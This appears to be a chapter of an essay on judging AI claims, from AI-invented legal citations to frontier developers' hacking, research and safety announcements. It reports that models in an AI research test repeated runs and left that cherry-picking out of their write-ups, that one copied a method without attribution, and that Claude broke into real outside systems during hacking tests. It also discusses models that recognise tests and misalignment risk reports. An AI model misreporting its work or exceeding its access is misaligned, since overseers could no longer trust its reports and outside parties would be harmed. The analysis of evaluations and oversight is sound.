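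American appeals courts have applied the duty to verify even where nobody meant to deceive. The courts in *Farris* and *Dec v. Mullin* did not require proof of bad faith, according to Bobb's *When AI Hallucinates, Federal Courts Are Drawing Differing Lines on Lawyer Sanctions* (2026). In *Dec*, the Seventh Circuit only admonished the lawyer, because the few false citations did not affect the result and the lawyer accepted responsibility. Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs*, which comments on *Farris*, advises lawyers not to leave the checking to non-lawyer staff.

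Many judges have added their own rules. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) counts more than 100 American orders, from bans on AI-written filings to requirements to disclose AI use. Florida replaced its local rules on AI with one statewide rule, which took effect on 15 June 2026. Under the Florida Supreme Court's *In re* (2026), anyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. Local courts may no longer require people to disclose AI use or make a separate certification about it.

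Signers promise that there are good grounds for the document only "to the best of" their knowledge, but their promise about citations has no such limit. An honest mistake in a citation could therefore break the rule, although judges decide whether to punish it. The rule is less clear about whether a case is "accurately cited" if the reference is correct but the case doesn't support the argument.

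A columnist in NY Daily Record (2026) found it surreal that a court had to write this down. The promise restates an old duty, but it may prompt some people to check at the last point when checking can still help. No published trial appears to have measured whether it has this effect.

Supporters of stricter rules can point out that false citations waste the time of opponents and judges to save time for the person who skipped the check. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers check AI drafts because the penalties for skipping the check outweigh the effort of doing it. New cases keep appearing, so penalties don't deter everyone. A court could go further and require filers to attach every page they cite, which would force them to open the sources.

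That would be easy for a firm with a Westlaw subscription, but it could be a serious obstacle for someone without a lawyer. Liu and colleagues note that the federal courts' own database charges by the page, and that commercial services can charge up to $100 a search. Free collections are incomplete and do not show whether a decision is still good law. The researchers fear that heavy penalties without a practical way to check cases would make self-represented litigants give up AI, while professionals kept its benefits. In Canada, where a free public database covers nearly all recent judgments, a tribunal could fairly expect litigants to look up their cases.

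Many people without lawyers may not know that they need to check AI legal advice. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed 153 Reddit accounts of people using AI for legal problems. Only a minority described verifying the advice, for example by comparing several models. The others may have checked without mentioning it, but many seem to have trusted the advice because it sounded like a lawyer's.

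Bans and disclosure duties also burden careful users. A lawyer who has read every case must still disclose that she used AI, and may attract suspicion for it, while a careless lawyer can stay silent. Florida's approach is better on this point because it regulates the accuracy of the filing, however the signer wrote it. For self-represented litigants, courts should combine this approach with free access to case law and a plain warning when they file.

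### Learning from errors

Encountering errors seems to make people more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* surveyed 380 Indian law students, and those who had already encountered invented citations reported checking more often. The answers are self-reported, and students who check more are also more likely to find invented citations, so the survey cannot show which came first.

A firm can learn more by recording every AI error it finds, including those its reviewers catch, along with the tool, the task and the step that missed the error. If errors cluster in one kind of task, the firm has reason to restrict AI use for that task or repeat the test on closed matters. The record will still omit errors that nobody noticed.

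A firm can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting known errors in drafts. It should remove any that remain before the drafts leave the office. Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors and also find six real ones. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the drafts contained about ten real errors, and the reviewers missed about four. The firm should also delete an important case or clause from some of the drafts, because reviewers who spot false statements well may still miss omissions.

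## How to judge a frontier developer's capability announcement

A law firm can test a drafting tool on its closed matters, but outsiders can seldom test the boldest claims of a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general AI models. The developer may withhold the model, or the claim may concern a danger that nobody would want to try out. In 2026, however, outside researchers examined several such claims closely enough to show which parts the evidence supported.

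### Anthropic's "leap" in hacking

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic called this "a leap in these cyber skills".

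Most outsiders had to take that on trust. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" because it was unclear how the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, answers critics who had called him alarmist and puts the odds that they were right at 50/50.

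Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) collected the public evidence. An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it, so the paper began by separating these two steps. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index for exploits. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had seen no difference between the two models, partly because they were looking at scores from an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic released. Several older benchmarks had also become too easy to separate the two models.

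The evidence on finding flaws was much weaker, since every benchmark for it was too easy. Epoch AI instead looked at 21 organisations' records of serious flaws, which exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so organisations were searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget.

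Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, and raised four false alarms. The project's lead saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools. That counts against a leap in capability, though even a far better tool would find little in code with few flaws left.

The claim about exploiting flaws is easier to check than the claim about finding them. An exploit either takes control of the program or fails, but after a search for flaws nobody knows how many remain. The same problem misled Bechtel's lawyers.

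The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, adds that AISI could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Anthropic's claim was therefore well supported for writing exploits, uncertain for finding flaws, and untested against the defences a bank would have.

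### Whether a benchmark measures what it names

Epoch AI's notes on its benchmarks show that a score can be a loose measure of the skill named in a benchmark's title. CyberGym gives a model a description of a known flaw and asks it to crash the program, but the instructions do not make clear that the crash must come from that flaw. Models can nearly always cause some crash, so a lower score may partly reflect a misunderstanding of the rules. ExploitGym tests models on 898 flaws, but its makers estimate that only 60% to 70% allow the required attack. If the true share is 65%, a model that scores 50% has solved about 77% of the solvable tasks.

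The test software can matter more than the choice of model. On the public part of ARC, a puzzle-based test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. According to *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the score rose to 38.3% when testers let the model keep its reasoning and condensed older material instead of deleting it. A developer could accurately quote the higher figure, and a critic the lower one.

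*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, tests models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% under a stricter scoring rule that required a model to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants.

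Much of that drop comes from the same arithmetic as with contract clauses, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent answers all right only about 89% of the time. But the lower figure is still useful to someone who wants software to read 10,000 invoices overnight. They need to know how often it makes mistakes, and a single-try score of 97% sounds better than it is for that purpose.

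The lower figure can also mislead. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam is therefore built from questions already known to cause errors, and a critic who wrote that the best AI "fails one easy question in seven" would also be overclaiming. Almost three-quarters of the wrong answers involved looking at pictures, which matters to a firm with scanned leases but hardly at all to one with clean text.

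Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that a competitor's model came first on Google's exam, with 92.4%. That is some reassurance that Google did not choose the questions to suit its own models, which remains a doubt about LawGeex's contest.

### Models that oversold their own research

Several developers say they are building AI that can do AI research. According to The Decoder, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, with little instruction. OpenAI also said that the amount of text its models produced per researcher had more than doubled. That figure measures how much the models are used, but it is little help in judging the research, just as the number of pages a lawyer writes is little help in judging her cases.

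*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test run by Epoch AI. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on graphics processors and asked them to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. It compared their results with a method recently published by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or could use the internet.

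On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also slowed training, and adjusting for that lowered the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If a useless method's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be, on average, about 1.5 points above the true level. Fable 5 wrote while working that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The FTC tried to make this kind of selective reporting harder for DoNotPay by ordering it to keep its unfavourable tests. A developer that relied on such write-ups could publish an exaggerated claim without any person intending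 to exaggerate.

The result does not contradict OpenAI's announcement, because running an established training process is a different task from inventing a better one. It also covers only one problem, so it can't show how much research AI can do. But another group reached a similar result with a different method. *Evaluations and Measurement* describes how CRUX, a project at Princeton, had the original researchers grade papers that agents wrote on their questions, and the researchers rejected the papers. CRUX had written down its predictions beforehand, which makes any surprise harder to explain away.

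Epoch AI could not simply repeat its test on newer models, because a test of invention stops working once the answer is public. GPT-6 Astra did better, but the human paper was probably in its training data, and it reproduced part of that paper's method without attribution.

### Answers that anyone can check

Readers can check some announcements directly. In September 2026 Stephen Weis of Anthropic, working with Claude, factored RSA-896, a 270-digit product of two large primes (PostQuantum.com, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2026). Finding the primes took a great deal of computing, but anyone can multiply them on a laptop in a fraction of a second and see whether the product matches. They don't have to trust Anthropic, see its tests or know anything about Claude. Claude also couldn't have copied the answer, because nobody had published it.

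The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem works in much the same way. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, in an argument that only specialists can follow. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of AI agents under one researcher took 11 days to write the proof in a form that a computer can check. A proof checker then tests whether every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. People still have to check that the statement being proved is Fermat's theorem and that the proof rests on no extra assumptions, but this takes far less work than reading the proof.

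However, multiplying the two primes confirms only that the factorization is correct. The claim "Claude factored RSA-896" is also about who did the work, which this check can't confirm. The AI agents adapted existing open-source software, and a person directed them. As with any other claim, an outsider would need the records of the work to judge how much the model contributed.

Only a few parts of a legal memorandum can be checked this way, such as whether a cited case exists. No comparable check can confirm a conclusion on which competent lawyers disagree, or show that the memo leaves nothing out. Even Harvey's all-pass rate is based only on the points that somebody thought to write down.

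### "Low risk" and the evidence for it

A safety assessment is even harder to check, because it is largely about what the tests might have missed. In August 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models as of July 15, where misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It rated the risk low, having previously called it "very low".

The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight main claims. Three of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can keep hidden, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

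Waiting for events does not help much either, because one year without a catastrophe hardly distinguishes a 1% annual risk from a 10% risk. Such a year would be 99% likely in the first case and 90% likely in the second.

Anthropic's search for past misbehaviour missed relevant records, the problem that Blair and Maron measured in 1985. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 records of hacking tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The company reported three. In August, staff collecting records for an outside evaluator noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

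The second search also found all four known incidents, which is encouraging. But a search that catches only 80% of such incidents would find all four about 41% of the time, so it may have missed others. All four happened because a testing partner had mistakenly connected the model to the internet, and a search that is good at finding incidents of that kind could be worse at finding other kinds.

The outside evaluator was METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It was less persuaded by Anthropic's training and monitoring. It also found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident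 that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

A conclusion can be right even if the argument for it is poor, but it may not stay right for long. A model's limited ability is reassuring only until a stronger model arrives, and it is hard to establish. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tried had solved. METR concluded that its tasks could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It thought the model probably could not run a research project of several weeks by itself, but based that view partly on information from Anthropic.

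A company selling software has to show that it can do at least what the advertisement says, so one good test result is evidence for the claim. When a company claims that its model is too weak to be dangerous, it has to show an upper limit on what the model can do. A poor test result is weak evidence of that limit, because a better prompt or better test software might have raised the score, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC.

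METR was also less free than an opponent in a lawsuit. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve what METR (2026) published about GPT-5.6 Sol.

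METR got far more access for a second project, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Readers can see METR's conclusion but have to trust METR about the evidence that was removed. That is still better than having to trust Thomson Reuters' unpublished figure of 90%, because METR does not sell the product.

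Outside review has made a visible difference. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claims about the risks of automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the July models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

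### How far the record in law carries over

The lesson from law should apply to frontier developers, first because their incentives are similar. They compete for customers and investors as legal publishers do, and by late October Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public. Their most important tests are private, like IBM's studies of STAIRS. Their wording can also be as loose. The legal AI claim "hallucination-free" was true if hallucination meant a citation without a working link, and "a leap in these cyber skills" was much better supported for one of the two skills than for the other. One of the best-known legal overclaims, that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, came from a frontier developer.

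The main reason for caution in judging new claims by past ones is that people remember false claims more often than true ones. They write articles and court opinions about claims that failed, but few about software that worked as advertised. Suppose companies make 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and that 80% of the false claims become well known but only 10% of the true ones do. The public would then remember 80 false claims and 90 true ones, and conclude that almost half were false when only a tenth were. Nobody has counted the claims made for legal AI since the 1980s, so the share that were overclaims is unknown.

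Companies also differ in how they support their claims. DoNotPay sold its legal features without testing whether they performed like a lawyer. Anthropic published a long argument for its low-risk rating, listed the argument's weaknesses, and gave an outside group an internal version to criticise. That doesn't make the argument good, as METR found, but the difference between the two companies is useful evidence when judging their claims. In the two Anthropic cases above, outsiders supported half of the hacking claim and agreed with the risk rating. Neither result justifies assuming that a frontier developer's claims are usually false.

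Refutations also go out of date. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and everyday puzzles, was known for showing that ordinary people beat every AI model. Its makers have since struck out the words "Still Surpasses" in their page's heading, along with a sentence saying that people outscored the best model at the time, Claude Fable, by 83.7% to 81.9%. The page's introduction still says that people outperform the best models, so anyone who quotes it repeats a finding the makers have withdrawn. The human score came from only nine people, so the 1.8-point gap was always weak evidence that people did better.

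A test that refuted a developer's claim can become too old to be evidence about the current product, but the original claim was still false. IBM was wrong about recall in the 1980s, even though later software reached 77% in public tests. A critic who cites the Stanford study against a tool released in late 2026 needs a newer test, and so does a company that wants to say the problem is gone.

The questions asked of legal AI therefore apply to a frontier developer's claims better than any failure rate from law does. A reader can ask any developer about the task, the material, the comparison, the scoring and the conditions of use. How much to discount a claim should depend on the answers and on whether the developer had its evidence before making the claim, as the FTC required of DoNotPay.

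### Warnings of danger

Readers who have learned to distrust sales claims may be tempted to distrust warnings just as much. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview was both a sales claim and a warning, since a model that can break into any browser is impressive and dangerous. The sceptic Marcus quotes suspected the company of "planting seeds in the hype garden".

However, a company can lose business by giving a warning. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses decisions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says cost the company business, including the delay of Mythos and strict filters on biology questions. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who is often critical of Anthropic, accepts that these decisions were expensive but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. These mixed motives are a reason to examine the evidence for a warning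 rather than dismiss it.

The scoring rule should change too, because a lawyer needs a tool that is right every time, while an attacker can try again and needs to succeed only once. According to Epoch AI, AISI ran Mythos Preview ten times on a simulated attack that no other model had completed, and it succeeded three times. That success rate would make a product useless, but an attacker who kept trying would eventually succeed.

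| Chance of success on one try | At least one success in ten tries | Ten successes in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | almost never |
| 90% | almost always | 35% |
| 97% | almost always | 74% |

These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that a failed attack does not alert the defender, though it often would. They still show why unreliability, the usual complaint about AI products, offers little protection against misuse.

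The consequences of being wrong differ even more. Suppose a hospital manager can buy a drafting tool for $100,000 that will save the hospital $150,000 if the seller's claim is true. If she is 80% confident in the claim, the expected saving is $120,000 and the tool is worth buying. If past overclaims lead her to cut that confidence to 20%, the expected saving is only $30,000 and she should not buy it.

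Now suppose a developer warns that new models can break into the hospital's records system. Faster security updates would cost $100,000 and prevent a break-in that would cost $5 million. The manager first puts the chance of a break-in at 20%, then cuts it by three-quarters, as before, to 5%. The expected loss is still $250,000, so she should pay for the updates, even though the same discount rightly led her to reject the purchase. A more expensive precaution, such as disconnecting the records system, would need better evidence.

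A developer's reassurance is closer to advertising than to a warning, since it helps sell the product and keep regulators away. Mowshowitz recounts that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, criticized Anthropic over a letter to Congress about the incidents in which Claude broke into outsiders' systems. The company wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, not as evidence that the model had the wrong goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better.
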